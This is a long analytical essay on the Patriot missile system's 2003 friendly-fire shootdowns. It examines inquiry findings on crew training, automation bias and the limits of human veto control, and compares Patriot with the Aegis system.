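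By the following day, Echo Battery had learned to distrust the display. It showed fifteen ballistic missiles at once while the crew had no contact with the battalion. Echo had authority to fire in that situation, but its officers held back, and the sources believed the tracks were friendly aircraft. Holding fire was fortunate, but it exposed the same gap in the crew's preparation. Soldiers who cannot tell true tracks from false ones can only believe or disbelieve the system, and holding fire could have been disastrous if one of the fifteen missiles had been real.

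### What the boards found about training

The British board listed Patriot's firing doctrine and crew training among the causes of the Tornado's loss. It found that crews "are trained to react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". Hawley later described the force's culture with three precepts in almost the same words, so the board's published finding supports all of them except the phrase "without question". Before the war, two soldiers of Echo Battery, neither of them involved in the shootdown, had described their jobs to Riggs in similar terms. Both spoke of thinking quickly and reacting fast, and one added staying calm and making the right decision.

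The British board found that crews lacked practice in recognising false alarms. Without that practice, teaching them to act quickly did harm, although speed is sensible to teach crews who must stop ballistic missiles. A trainee who meets only real threats in a simulator learns that a missile symbol means a missile. Because a quick shot is never a mistake in these exercises, hesitation looks like a failing. The trainee also gets no practice in the checks that would reveal an error, such as looking up a track's speed or asking the battalion what else is flying.

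This expectation was badly wrong in Kuwait. Riggs reported hundreds of false missile tracks during the war, while NBC News reported that Iraq fired 17 missiles at Kuwait. The counts are not strictly comparable, since several batteries could report the same false track, but a missile symbol on a Patriot display was probably false more often than real.

After the battalion saw false tracks, it tried to train crews for them, but Raytheon's trainer with the unit told the soldiers he could not get the Patriot system to reproduce them, so crews had no way to rehearse. That excuses the people in the unit more than it excuses the Army. An instructor can teach soldiers to doubt a symbol without reproducing the fault exactly, for example through an exercise in which a friendly aircraft appears as a missile. The Army had reason to create such an exercise because, as Scharre notes, Patriot batteries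 had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training.

Hawley reports that the Army's own board criticised the training more broadly, finding that it emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking and problem solving. A rote drill is a fixed sequence of steps that a crew repeats until it can perform them quickly and without mistakes. Crews need such drills, because a crew that fumbles with switches will lose an engagement it should win. But units also certified crews for the operational rotation once they had completed the drills, and no part of that process tested whether a crew could tell when the correct procedure was leading to the wrong result.

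*Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) repeats a second finding from the Army board, which wanted the service to "re-look the level of expertise" that soldiers needed to operate such a lethal weapon in modern war. This finding is more serious than the complaint about drills because it suggests that soldiers could master everything the Army demanded of them and still not know enough to control the weapon. It also helps explain how the British could describe the crew that shot down the Tornado as fully trained, since the crew had met a standard that was too low.

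The two boards reached similar conclusions about training. The British board examined why one crew had fired in a single engagement, while the Army's board drew a lesson about Patriot operators as a whole. The inquiries were not fully independent, because the investigators shared information and the British had access to statements from American witnesses. Still, the British had lost two airmen and the Army had the Patriot's reputation to protect, so they had little common interest in blaming the training.

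The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) expressed regret for the three deaths, praised the system for destroying all nine ballistic missiles it had engaged, and promised changes to hardware, software and tactics. It also said that Patriot's operators "receive extensive training in a highly realistic, joint service environment". The British summary had been public for seven months by then. The Army may have been describing training as it stood after the war, but the statement does not mention that investigators had found problems with the earlier training.

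### The dispute over the reprimand

The Army board recommended that the tactical director receive a general officer reprimand for the loss of the F/A-18. This formal censure from a general can end an officer's career. According to Hawley, the board's stated reason was that the director had enough evidence at the time to stop the engagement after the missiles had launched, but failed to do so.

Hawley considered the reprimand unwarranted and the board's reasoning an obvious case of hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was easier to foresee once one knows what it was. Investigators who know the target was an F/A-18 will notice each sign that pointed to one, but the director saw those signs among others that pointed to a missile. Hawley also argued that the crews in both shootdowns had done what the Army trained them to do and their commanders encouraged, at a time when people generally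 believed the system was more reliable than it was.

The timing favours Hawley. A Patriot crew can abort a missile in flight, but these were in flight only very briefly. Navy officials told White's father that the pilot had radioed that he saw the missiles launch, and the father said the missiles destroyed the aircraft in less than ten seconds. In that time, the director would have had to notice a launch he had not intended, realise that the target was false and get an order to the battery. Realising that the target was false is the hardest step to imagine, because he believed that a ballistic missile was about to hit American soldiers, and an early launch was no reason to abort if that was true.

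The board may have had evidence that it did not publish. But Riggs reported that none of the battalion's data recorders was working, which made it nearly impossible to reconstruct the engagement accurately. If so, the board had to rely largely on other records and on memory to establish what the director could have seen, and people remember an event differently once they know how it ended.

The board could have made a stronger case for the reprimand. Commanders had put the launchers on standby so that a person would check again before Patriot fired, and that night the person was the director. He removed the safeguard without making sure what mode the batteries were in. This criticism doesn't depend on hindsight, because the mode was a fact about his own battalion and mattered whether the track was real or false. Central Command's finding that someone had violated launch procedures also supports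 the criticism, although it doesn't identify who. Alpha Battery's officers had orders to fire and still checked the data, which is evidence that the force's habits did not make caution impossible.

Even this case has limits. Alpha's officers had more time, and the predicted point of impact was not their own position. Researchers had also found well before the war that people commonly and predictably forget which mode an automated system is in. The standby arrangement was only days old and depended on nobody making that error in the last seconds before an expected impact, so some of the responsibility belongs to the people who designed the arrangement.

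The board's own findings make its recommendation harder to defend. If the Army had trained its crews by rote and taught them to trust the system, it was holding one officer responsible for lacking judgement that it had never tried to develop. When the senior officer who had led the inquiry asked for Hawley's opinion, Hawley replied that research on human performance supported the board's conclusions and recommendations. He objected only to punishing an individual for a failure that he had warned of eleven years earlier and considered the Army's.

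Central Command announced in December 2004 that "no disciplinary action was warranted". This need not contradict Hawley, since the Army can treat a reprimand as an administrative measure and senior officers can reject a board's recommendation. Hawley does not record whether the director received a reprimand. White's father, a former Air Force pilot who flew in Vietnam, told the Washington Post that he did not want anyone punished and did not hold the young soldiers responsible. He objected that nobody had warned the pilots that Patriot was displaying friendly aircraft as enemy missiles, a complaint he had made to Riggs ten months earlier.

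## The Army Research Laboratory's investigation of 2004

In early 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded Fort Bliss and headed the Army's air defence artillery, sent an email asking how to "establish vigilance at the proper time". He described the operator's day as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". The email reached Hawley at the Army Research Laboratory with a note from his director containing only three question marks. Hawley recalls explaining that Patriot crews had shot down aircraft they shouldn't have. When the director remarked that Hawley didn't seem surprised, Hawley said he wasn't. He thought such accidents had been likely ever since the Army first switched Patriot to automatic mode and assumed that nothing else had to change.

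In his first discussion with Hawley's team, Vane complained of the operators' "lack of vigilance", their "lack of cognizance" of what the displays showed, and their "absolute trust in automation". Two of the eleven American Patriot engagements in the war had hit friendly aircraft, and he considered this 18% rate unacceptable. These remarks come from Hawley's reports. His 2011 article in Armed Forces Journal gives the milder phrase "unwarranted trust" instead of "absolute trust".

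According to Hawley, Vane wanted to know how the air defence branch had reached a point where friendly-fire accidents were almost inevitable. He did not want another reconstruction of the two engagements, because the boards of inquiry had already examined them in detail. The team therefore focused on explaining the condition of the whole Patriot force, and paid less attention to why individual soldiers had fired.

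### How the team worked

Hawley wrote the project's reports with two colleagues from the laboratory, Anna Mares and Cheryl Giammanco. The team spent most of the summer and autumn of 2004 on what it called a root cause analysis. They read documents from the boards of inquiry, interviewed people around Fort Bliss who knew the system, and watched Patriot units train and operate. They drew their approach from published guides to investigating human error and to case study research. They arranged their findings in a "logic model", a diagram in which each block is a condition that helps bring about the next. They briefed Vane in October 2004.

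*The Human Side of Automation*, a research review, was the first report to follow. Hawley and Mares discussed the project's results in *Developing Effective Human Supervisory Control for Air and Missile Defense Systems* (2006), and Hawley summarised the causal argument again in 2007.

The team called its work the Patriot Vigilance project, after Vane's complaint, but the name fits the accidents poorly. A lapse in vigilance means missing a signal or seeing it late. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado noticed the symbol, sent a challenge and made a decision in about a minute. The battalion in the second shootdown was also watching its screens closely, and had already seen many false missiles on them. In both cases, the difficulty was judging what the symbol meant, so neither of the team's two recommendations was about keeping operators alert.

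### Undisciplined automation

The logic model starts with "undisciplined automation". In 2005 Hawley and colleagues used the term for automated systems designed without proper regard for the people who must work with them. Hawley's later definition, which draws on 1997 work by the psychologists Parasuraman and Riley, also covers users who put such a system into service without considering its effect on human performance. Designers automate every function they can and leave the rest to the operator.

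The tasks that Patriot's automation left to the crew included catching the computer's classification errors. Hawley argues that the people who designed and tested the system paid little attention to what those tasks were, whether a crew could reasonably perform them, how to train soldiers for them, and how reliable the crew and the computer would be together. In the Tornado engagement, the crew had to recognise that what the display showed as an anti-radiation missile was a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

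If the computer misidentifies a friendly aircraft as a missile with probability p, and the crew catches a share c of those errors before the battery fires, the chance of a wrongful shot at any one friendly aircraft is p × (1 − c). The Army's operational tests had shown that p was not zero. The people responsible for Patriot assumed that c was close to one but did not measure it. If a crew approves whatever the computer recommends, c is zero, and having people at the consoles makes friendly aircraft no safer. Hawley likewise wrote in the Armed Forces Journal that extensive automation and badly trained operators can together produce a system that is fully automated in practice.

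The rest of the model covers the conditions that, in the team's view, kept c low. The developers left known classification faults uncorrected, the force had a "blind faith in technology", units trained by rote, and the Army put inexperienced soldiers at the consoles. These conditions led to what Hawley calls automation misuse, particularly automation bias. He warned against blaming the crews too much, because designers, software engineers, trainers and commanders had made the important decisions years earlier.

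Automation bias describes the first shootdown better than the second. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado accepted the system's classification and fired. In the second shootdown, near Karbala, the tactical director did not approve a launch but triggered one by accident. His battalion had also complained about false tracks, which is hard to reconcile with absolute trust in the system.

The idea of undisciplined automation explains the second accident better. Patriot had no proper control that combined automatic mode with a human decision before each launch, so commanders improvised one from the standby setting. This workaround failed when a hurried officer used the setting for its ordinary purpose.

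Hawley and colleagues considered modern air defence too complex to conduct without automation, so they did not argue for returning to manual control. They objected to automating a task without working out what the change would require of the crew.

### Two recommendations, and similar advice from outside the Army

The team's first recommendation in October 2004 was to redefine the operators' roles so that they had "meaningful human oversight" of the system. By this, Hawley and colleagues meant supervision that operators exercise in practice. One part of it is positive human control, in which operators consciously judge whether to fire instead of simply accepting the system's recommendation.

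In 2007, Hawley broadened this recommendation to say that the Army should re-examine its whole approach to automation and the relations between levels of command, as well as the operators' roles. The Army could redefine those roles largely by rewriting procedures, but complying with the broader version implied changes to software, consoles and headquarters.

The second recommendation was to develop more effective crews and to reconsider how much expertise a system as lethal as Patriot requires. The team took this wording from the Army's board of inquiry. Hawley explains in the Armed Forces Journal that the team deliberately wrote "expertise" rather than "training". They meant the ability to use deep technical and tactical knowledge to think critically about a developing situation, and they believed that ordinary Army training did not produce it.

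From August 2003 to June 2004, a task force of the Defense Science Board, a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, also studied Patriot's performance in the war. Its full report (Defense Science Board, 2005) is classified, but Hawley and colleagues quote two unclassified passages. In the first, the board advised moving Patriot towards "more of a 'man-in-the-loop' philosophy", in which operators would know what the system was doing during an engagement and control it. In the second, it called for training on "confusing and complex scenarios that contain unbriefed surprises".

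An unbriefed surprise is an event that the instructors don't announce beforehand, such as a friendly aircraft that appears on the display as a missile. Hawley and colleagues added that replaying the anomalies of 2003 would not be enough, because those were examples of a larger class, and a crew drilled on them could still fail when it met a different one. The researchers wanted operators to understand that the system would usually but not always be right, and to avoid both blind faith in it and wholesale mistrust.

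Hawley presents the board's advice as reinforcing his team's, and dates it to a month after the October briefing. The task force had actually finished in June, before the team had done most of its work, so it did not get its conclusions from that briefing. But some of its sources overlapped with the team's. The task force heard from the Army's investigators and from the officer who managed Patriot's requirements for the Army's training command, whose office later asked Hawley's team for further reports. The two groups' conclusions therefore support each other, but less strongly than those of two wholly separate inquiries would.

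They also weighted the causes differently. The Defense Science Board named three shortfalls. Only one concerned how Patriot itself operated, including its largely automatic procedures, its displays and software, and the training that taught operators to trust the software. The other two applied to the coalition's air defences in general. Mode 4, the encrypted friend-or-foe system, had worked very poorly, as it had in many earlier exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had found the resolve to fix it. The air defence systems also shared far less information than people assumed, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".

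Better crews could not have fixed either of those problems. The laboratory specialized in human factors and a general had asked it about vigilance, so it was always likely to concentrate on operators and their training. The board's list shows how much of the problem lay outside the cabin.

### How much the evidence supports

The project was a retrospective study of two accidents with no comparison group, and most of the causes in its logic model were present throughout the Patriot force. The crews that fired on friendly aircraft came from the same training system and culture as those that engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles, apparently without a miss. So did Alpha Battery's officers, who examined the data and held their fire. These shared causes can explain why the force was vulnerable, but not why one battery fired and another did not.

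Hawley's summaries of the project contain little data. In describing the method, he does not give the number of interviews or say whether the team spoke to the soldiers involved in the shootdowns. The team watched Patriot units train in 2004, more than a year after the shootdowns. Its most striking evidence about the culture before the war comes from phrases in the boards' classified reports. Even the Defense Science Board, which heard from several sets of investigators, often found "insufficient data to pin down the exact causes of failure".

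The 18% rate that troubled Vane is also less informative than it looks, because it depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If Patriot had engaged thirty ballistic missiles instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have produced a rate of about 6%. The Defense Science Board compared the accidents with the number of chances for error. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, and about sixty Patriot batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times, so even a very low probability of failure could result in a friendly-fire shootdown. Two shootdowns in 41,000 sorties is about one in 20,000, which weakens the claim that accidents were almost inevitable because of how the crews thought and trained. With so many friendly aircraft in the air, a well-prepared force might also have shot one down.

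Hawley had warned about Patriot's automation eleven years before the war, and his team based its first report on his old paper. In 2011 he wrote that the most surprising thing about the assessment was that it held no surprises. An investigator who already has an explanation may notice what fits it and overlook the rest, and the poor match between automation bias and the Karbala shootdown may be an example.

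On the other hand, he formed his view before the accidents, so it was not a product of hindsight. The British and American boards, which had no stake in his theory, also criticised the crews' training, and the Defense Science Board independently objected to the degree of automation. This is good evidence that the Army had prepared its crews badly to supervise Patriot, but it does not establish how many wrongful shots better preparation would have prevented.

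The Army could have addressed that question with an experiment by training some crews in the usual way and others to look for the computer's errors, running both groups through simulated battles containing misclassified aircraft, and counting how many each group shot down. This would have measured c directly. The idea was plausible, since Hawley had helped build a system for scoring operators on a Patriot simulator in 1982. But Vane had asked for an explanation and a remedy, and the team gave him both within months.

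### The argument that the software's makers matter more

In *Machine Failing*, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding (2024) looks for the causes of the shootdowns much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. It has traditionally used a "waterfall" process, in which officials settle the requirements first and a contractor then designs, builds and tests the software in sequence. The soldiers who will use the system have little say until the end, when major changes are expensive.

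Ding argues that this leads to accidents in three ways. First, soldiers get controls that are awkward to use. Hawley told him in an interview that an early Patriot interface was so sensitive that "an insect could land on it even and change the settings". The Army fielded it anyway, having already paid for it.

Second, developers fail to foresee how soldiers will use the equipment. In February 1991 a Scud hit an American barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, killing 28 soldiers, after a Patriot battery failed to intercept it. The software had a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. Specialists knew of the error and had written a correction, but gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

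Third, testers find a hazard too late for anyone to redesign the system. Ding's example from 2003 is the Patriot's tendency to mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, which was known but not corrected.

Ding and Hawley both trace the accidents to decisions that developers made long before 2003, and both object to leaving operators with whatever the software cannot handle. They agree partly because Ding draws on Hawley's publications as well as the interview, so his article does not independently confirm Hawley's account. Ding also suggests that the Patriot Vigilance project began by examining the operators' alertness and only later turned to how the Army had developed the system. According to Hawley's summaries, however, the October 2004 briefing already traced the crews' failings to earlier decisions by developers and engineers.

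Ding and Hawley disagree about what better crews could have achieved. Ding thinks even more experienced operators probably would not have reduced the risk much, because Patriot's identification problems left them too little time and information to overrule the computer. He calls reliance on the operators' adaptability an "end-of-pipe solution". In the arithmetic above, he believes c could never have been high and the Army should have reduced p. Hawley's second recommendation makes sense only if expertise can raise c by a useful amount.

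The Tornado engagement mostly supports Ding's argument. The isolated crew had almost nothing to check the symbol against. An expert might have asked whether Iraq had a missile that behaved like the track on the screen, but would have had about a minute to think of the question and act on the answer. That figure comes from the British board that investigated the accident, so it is probably better than the estimate Hawley once gave of less than ten seconds. If Hawley's estimate is right, his case for expertise is even weaker in this engagement. Narrower criteria for classifying anti-radiation missiles could have kept the false symbol off the screen without requiring any skill from the crew.

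The events of the night the F/A-18 was lost support Hawley more than Ding. Alpha Battery's decision to hold fire is evidence that crews could sometimes catch the computer's mistakes, although its officers had more time than Echo Battery's, and one good decision cannot show how often others would have made it. Still, Ding's argument about time and information does not apply equally to every engagement. He also concedes that the false tracks behind this shootdown would have been hard to find during development.

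Ding's treatment of the friend-or-foe equipment is less convincing. He writes that the Defense Science Board found fault with identification technology developed by Raytheon, Patriot's main contractor. In its public summary, the board did not blame Raytheon and described combat identification as a problem that went beyond Patriot. The Tornado's power failure and the codes that nobody had loaded are also poor examples of a flawed process for buying Patriot's software.

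Listening to soldiers earlier would probably not have been enough either. The Army already knew about the classification errors. Hawley writes that the soldiers and officials who represented the users went along with the developers' lack of urgency because the 1991 war had convinced them that the system worked. He also observes that operators new to a system's functions often "don't know what they don't know". Even with a faster way to reach the contractor, such users would have given little warning about classification errors. This part of the failure was cultural, and Ding gives culture less weight than Hawley does.

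Ding's evidence has limits similar to those of the laboratory's study. He compares three accidents with one success, the US Air Force's flight-planning software for the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. Programmers continually revised that software with its users. He acknowledges that this was a single operation and that a mistake there would have had different consequences. None of his cases is an air defence system built in the way he recommends, so they cannot be used to estimate how much lower p would have been.

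His argument is strongest as a warning against relying on crew training instead of repairing software with known faults. But a repair also depends on people who understand the system. If the criteria were narrowed to Iraq's weapons, as the British board wanted, they could be wrong in the next war, and the first crew to encounter the error would need to know enough to doubt the symbol on its screen.

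## Why the crew's power to veto gave little control

Ding and Hawley disagree about how many of the computer's mistakes a better crew could have caught, but nobody disputes that the crews had the power to stop a shot. Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications* quotes Raytheon's description of Patriot as having "automated operations" with a "man-in-the-loop (human) override". Hawley and colleagues explained in their 2005 report why such an override protects friendly aircraft less than it appears to. They relied on half a century of research on people who supervise machines. Much of that research came from cockpits, factories and power stations and very little from air defence, so their argument about Patriot is partly an analogy.

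### Patriot on Sheridan's scale

The engineer Thomas Sheridan became interested in supervisory control through spaceflight, where signals can take minutes or hours to arrive and a distant craft has to manage some things for itself. In 1992 he published a scale of ten levels of automation, which Hawley and colleagues adapted:

| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the operator does everything |
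| 2 | Offers a complete set of possible actions |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one action |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the operator approves |
| 6 | Gives the operator a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if it decides to |
| 10 | Acts alone and ignores the operator |

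They did not assign numbers to Patriot's modes, but semi-automatic mode fits level 5 and automatic mode fits level 6. If the crew hesitates, a real missile may get through in semi-automatic mode, while a false engagement goes ahead in automatic mode. In *Patriot Missile Supervisory Control Study*, a student project at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Bertuccelli (2004) called the two arrangements management by consent and management by exception.

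In the 1987 version of Patriot, soldiers could reduce the guaranteed time for objections to zero, which raised automatic mode close to level 7 on the scale.

A single automation level also can't describe how the system divides its work. Patriot's computer classified tracks the same way in every firing mode. If the battery that shot down the Tornado was in semi-automatic mode, as Scharre reports, its crew made the firing decision at level 5, but the computer classified the aircraft at about level 7. Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens advised in 2000 that designers choose a level for each function separately, according to how reliable the automation is and what happens when it fails. They wanted people to stay actively involved even where full automation would perform better in theory. By that standard, Patriot's crews most needed a part in classification, because the computer was known to misclassify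 tracks and a mistake could kill people.

### How supervision breaks down

According to the vigilance research that Hawley and colleagues drew on, operators can stay attentive for only half an hour, much less than a shift at the console. Designers usually check whether a job will overload the operator, but the researchers thought too little work could be the worse problem. Automation can also leave operators with less to do and more to watch, because a complex system has more parts whose status can change. A Patriot crew had to keep track of the operating mode and the launchers as well as the sky. Hawley adds that sustained watching is hard and stressful, and that it is unrealistic to expect operators to keep it up.

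Operators who only monitor also lose track of the situation, and they need time to catch up before they can make a decision. Hawley interprets General Vane's "one minute of panic" as the crew's scramble to catch up. Bertuccelli's rough estimate was that a crew needs 10 to 60 seconds to verify and identify a target, which is consistent with the minute or so that the British board said the crew that shot down the Tornado had. A crew that uses half of that time to work out what is happening has very little left to question whether the symbol is correct.

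Hawley and colleagues also warned that people working with automation interact less, so their coordination may have deteriorated by the time they need it. For a Patriot crew, coordination includes asking the battalion whether friendly aircraft are expected.

Crews become complacent after long periods of reliable operation. In an experiment that simulated a command-and-control task, Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman found that failures did more harm when the automation was more reliable. This complicates the case for fixing the software first but does not refute it. If a crew misses 40% of the computer's errors and a repair halves the number of errors, the crew would have to miss more than 80% of the remaining ones for the repair to leave friendly aircraft at greater risk.

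Unreliable automation causes a different problem, which is that operators lose trust in it. Hawley and colleagues cited research by Lee and Moray showing that trust recovers slowly after a failure, and that systematic faults undermine it until operators understand the pattern. The soldiers who saw false missiles in Kuwait had not found a pattern in them.

Asking a person to approve each action may not prevent complacency. Military Times' *The military's fabled human in the loop for AI is dangerously misleading* (2026), an opinion piece, describes a radiation therapy machine that often stopped with a poorly explained error message. Operators had to press a key to continue and got used to doing so dozens or hundreds of times a day. One operator restarted the machine repeatedly, unaware that each restart delivered another overdose. Patriot crews fired far too seldom in 2003 to form such a habit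 in combat. If they had it, they probably acquired it in simulators, where the recommendation to engage was always right.

Recent research on other forms of automation also suggests that a person's presence is a poor safeguard. Researchers who study people working with AI report in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) that bad predictions tend to make human experts perform worse. They also cite a 2025 study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, in which software developers took 19% longer to finish tasks with AI tools but believed they had been 20% faster. The developers misjudged how the tools affected their own work, and a Patriot operator who defers too readily to a computer may be equally unaware of it, although programming is very different from an air battle and AI tools have improved greatly since the study.

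The tasks left to the operator can themselves be a problem. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts proposed assigning each task to whichever does it better, a person or a machine. As machines grew more capable, some designers preferred to automate whatever they could, which leaves operators with the incoherent jobs that Hawley and colleagues warned about. A Patriot crew in automatic mode entered airspace limits in advance, watched the queue and changed the launchers' status. It was also supposed to notice when a classification was wrong. That required skill in working out for itself what a track was, which its other tasks gave it little chance to practice.

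Even an alert operator who understood the battle had few "decision leverage points", Hawley's term for the places where a person can change the computer's engagement logic. A hold on a single track or on all firing is one such point, but a better one might let the crew tell the computer to refer slow-moving "missiles" to a person and handle the fast ones itself.

In 2005 Hawley and colleagues had described the two modes more favorably, as a limited form of adjustable automation, because operators could hand work to the computer and take it back. But switching modes changed only who decided to fire. The computer remained in charge of classification, where the errors of 2003 began.

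Bode and Watts list poor vigilance from having too little to do as one of the key factors in the shootdowns, but neither crew was slow to notice what its screens showed. The lack of practice in judging tracks fits the Tornado engagement better, and the lack of leverage points fits the F/A-18 engagement better.

### What would count as control

In 2006 Hawley and colleagues described the operators' position as a Catch-22, an expression they took from earlier research on human error. Designers automate a task because they think the machine does it better than people, then keep people to notice when the machine is wrong. If designers could specify the right response to every situation, a computer would carry it out faster and more reliably than a person. People are therefore useful mainly in ambiguous cases, which demand more knowledge than routine ones. But the machine now does much of the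 work through which operators might have gained that knowledge.

The researchers wanted meaningful human oversight to be "actual and not theoretical or abstract", and to include positive human control based on "conscious problem solving and discernment". A crew that automatically approves the computer's recommendation has no positive control, even when the recommendation is correct. In the Armed Forces Journal, Hawley called the loss of effective control Patriot's primary human performance shortfall in the war.

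These definitions concern how operators reach a decision, so an inspector cannot check them by looking at the console. A log can record that someone pressed the engage switch but not whether that person thought about the decision.

According to Bode and Watts, US law has since 1987 barred ballistic missile defences from using lethal fire without an "affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority", but has never defined such a decision. Hawley writes that the rule had little effect on how the Army developed or used its air defences. Officials were confident they complied even when compliance meant little more than having "a warm body" at the controls.

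A crew that approves everything moves the system from level 5 on Sheridan's scale to something close to level 7, because the crew makes no judgement during the pause before launch. This is why Hawley calls a system in badly trained hands fully automated in practice.

Hawley had recommended proper crew training for years, but by 2017 he was no longer sure what "adequately trained" meant for someone supervising a nearly autonomous weapon. He thought reliably supervising a complex automated system was in many respects too much to expect of people. This goes further than his team's advice in 2004 and brings him closer to Ding's view. If no realistic amount of training is enough, the Army has to change the system or limit where it operates.

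### When a veto does more good than harm

A crew that can stop false engagements can also stop real ones by mistake. The following illustrative calculation does not come from the laboratory's reports.

Suppose that a share f of the engagements the computer proposes are false. The crew stops a false engagement with probability d, the catch rate written as c in the earlier formula, and stops a real one with probability m. For each proposal, the veto prevents f × d wrongful shots on average and lets through (1 − f) × m real threats. If both errors are equally costly, the veto does more good than harm when

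f × d > (1 − f) × m.

Hawley counts two wrongful engagements out of eleven, so f = 2/11 and the condition becomes d > 4.5 × m. If a crew wrongly stops one real engagement in ten, it has to stop more than 45% of the false ones for the veto to do more good than harm. If it wrongly stops more than about 22% of the real ones, the veto does net harm even if the crew stops every false one.

Bertuccelli noted that console simulators did not prepare operators for false targets. In an exercise without false targets, every veto is an error.

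The figure of two in eleven is imprecise. In 2017, Hawley described all eleven as ballistic missile engagements, but the computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile.

Sorting the engagements by what the crews saw changes the result. Ten began with a ballistic missile symbol, and one of those symbols was false, so d would have to exceed 9 × m. Only one engagement began with an anti-radiation missile symbol, and that symbol was false, so a crew going by that record would have stopped every such engagement. A single case is very little evidence, but it shows why crews need to know how reliable each kind of symbol is, not just how reliable Patriot is overall.

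The count of missiles that Patriot fired also omits the false engagements that crews prevented. Alpha Battery held its fire on one apparent missile, and Echo Battery did the same on fifteen the next day. If all sixteen were false and the computer would have engaged them, 18 of 27 proposed engagements were false, and d needed to be only half of m. These numbers depend on unnamed soldiers' accounts and on a guess about what the computer would have done. Still, they suggest that the power to stop a shot was more valuable in Iraq than the official engagement count implies.

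The assumption that both errors are equally harmful matters too. Bertuccelli estimated that failing to launch at a real missile could lead to thousands of deaths, while shooting down a friendly aircraft would kill fewer than ten people. If a missed missile is only ten times as harmful, and two in eleven engagements are false, d must exceed 45 × m. A crew that wrongly stops more than about 2% of real engagements then does net harm, however many false ones it stops. The estimate of thousands suits a chemical attack on a crowded target. The Scud that hit the barracks in Dhahran in 1991 killed 28 people, and many missiles would kill fewer, so the right ratio depends on what the battery is defending.

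A crew can stop more mistaken engagements by vetoing more often, but it will also stop more real ones. To stop more of the mistaken ones without stopping more of the real ones, it needs better information or better judgement. It could, for example, look up a track's speed before deciding. Bertuccelli would have expected crews who had seen many false targets to demand stronger evidence before accepting a symbol. He thought they had not, and suggested that time pressure and the fear of letting a missile through might explain why. However, he was working from public sources, and Echo Battery's restraint after the second shootdown shows that at least one crew did become more sceptical.

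### Aegis and other air defence systems

Comparing Patriot with Aegis, a US Navy radar and missile system carried by warships, partly tests whether automation alone explains the shootdowns. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the two. Both systems have one mode in which the computer picks out threats for a person to engage and another in which it fires unless a person stops it.

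CSET gave much the same explanation as the laboratory for the Patriot operators' excessive trust in the system, but also noted that the Army had told units in guidance from 2002 that automatic engagement was the default. CSET concluded more broadly that two organisations can use the same technology differently, and that choices about doctrine, training and certification can build automation bias into how people work.

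The two systems differ somewhat, however. CSET's own comparison shows that an Aegis crew can switch on separate rules for challenging aircraft in a given area, assigning identities, and removing tracks that look like clutter. Patriot has one automatic identification mode. Aegis therefore gives its crew more of the ways to influence the system that Hawley found lacking in Patriot, and some of the difference between the two services may come from the design of their systems.

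The Navy had also had trouble with how crews used automated systems. In 1988 the crew of the Aegis cruiser *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Bode and Watts explain that Aegis gave the crew correct information about the airliner's altitude, which the crew misread or disregarded. Some analysts call this under-trust, the opposite of the Patriot crews' error. Several senior people in the control room were reportedly unfamiliar and uncomfortable with their computerised roles.

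The Navy responded with years of research and changed the Aegis displays to remove obvious sources of error. According to Hawley and colleagues, the Navy also concluded that operators needed to learn to make decisions in situations their drills did not cover, and that crews had to train as teams. Hawley's group believed both lessons applied to Patriot. The Army could have learned them from the Navy instead of from its own accidents in 2003.

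It is harder to establish whether the Navy's approach made Aegis safer. A fair comparison would require knowing how many friendly aircraft each system tracked, and under what conditions. CSET cautioned that accidents remain possible even when an organisation works to reduce the bias. In December 2024, a month after CSET's study appeared, the Aegis cruiser *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Both aviators ejected and survived. In *Machine Failing*, Ding also attributes the *Vincennes* disaster partly to how the Navy and its contractors developed the software, so the case does not clearly support an explanation based on the crew.

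Bode and Watts see this problem across air defence. They catalogued 28 systems and examined four whose crews had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They argue that human control has become "meaningless" in some engagements because operators have too little time and information to deliberate, and successive upgrades have left them less to decide. In their view, governments now accept this reduced role as normal without having openly debated it.

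Bode and Watts argue that operators have meaningful control only if they understand how the system selects targets and where it is weak, understand the situation around them, and can examine the computer's choice before anyone fires. The crew that shot down the Tornado met none of these conditions. Bode and Watts want international law to set them. They regard thorough training as necessary but warn that it cannot solve the whole problem.

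Bode and Watts selected cases in which control had failed, so their study cannot show how often operators prevent a mistake. Alpha Battery's decision near Karbala is one example of an operator's check that worked. One of their cases also weakens the argument against automation. In January 2020 an Iranian crew shot down a Ukrainian airliner, killing 176 people. The crew had been warned of cruise missiles, could not reach its superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. Bode and Watts believe the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software would not have confused them. If so, the crew made a mistake that the software would have avoided.

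### The case for high automation

Hawley thinks highly automated air defence is clearly necessary against a saturation attack, in which an enemy fires too many ballistic missiles at once for people to deal with individually. In such an attack, operators who distrust the computer and insist on examining every target could do more harm than the errors they prevent.

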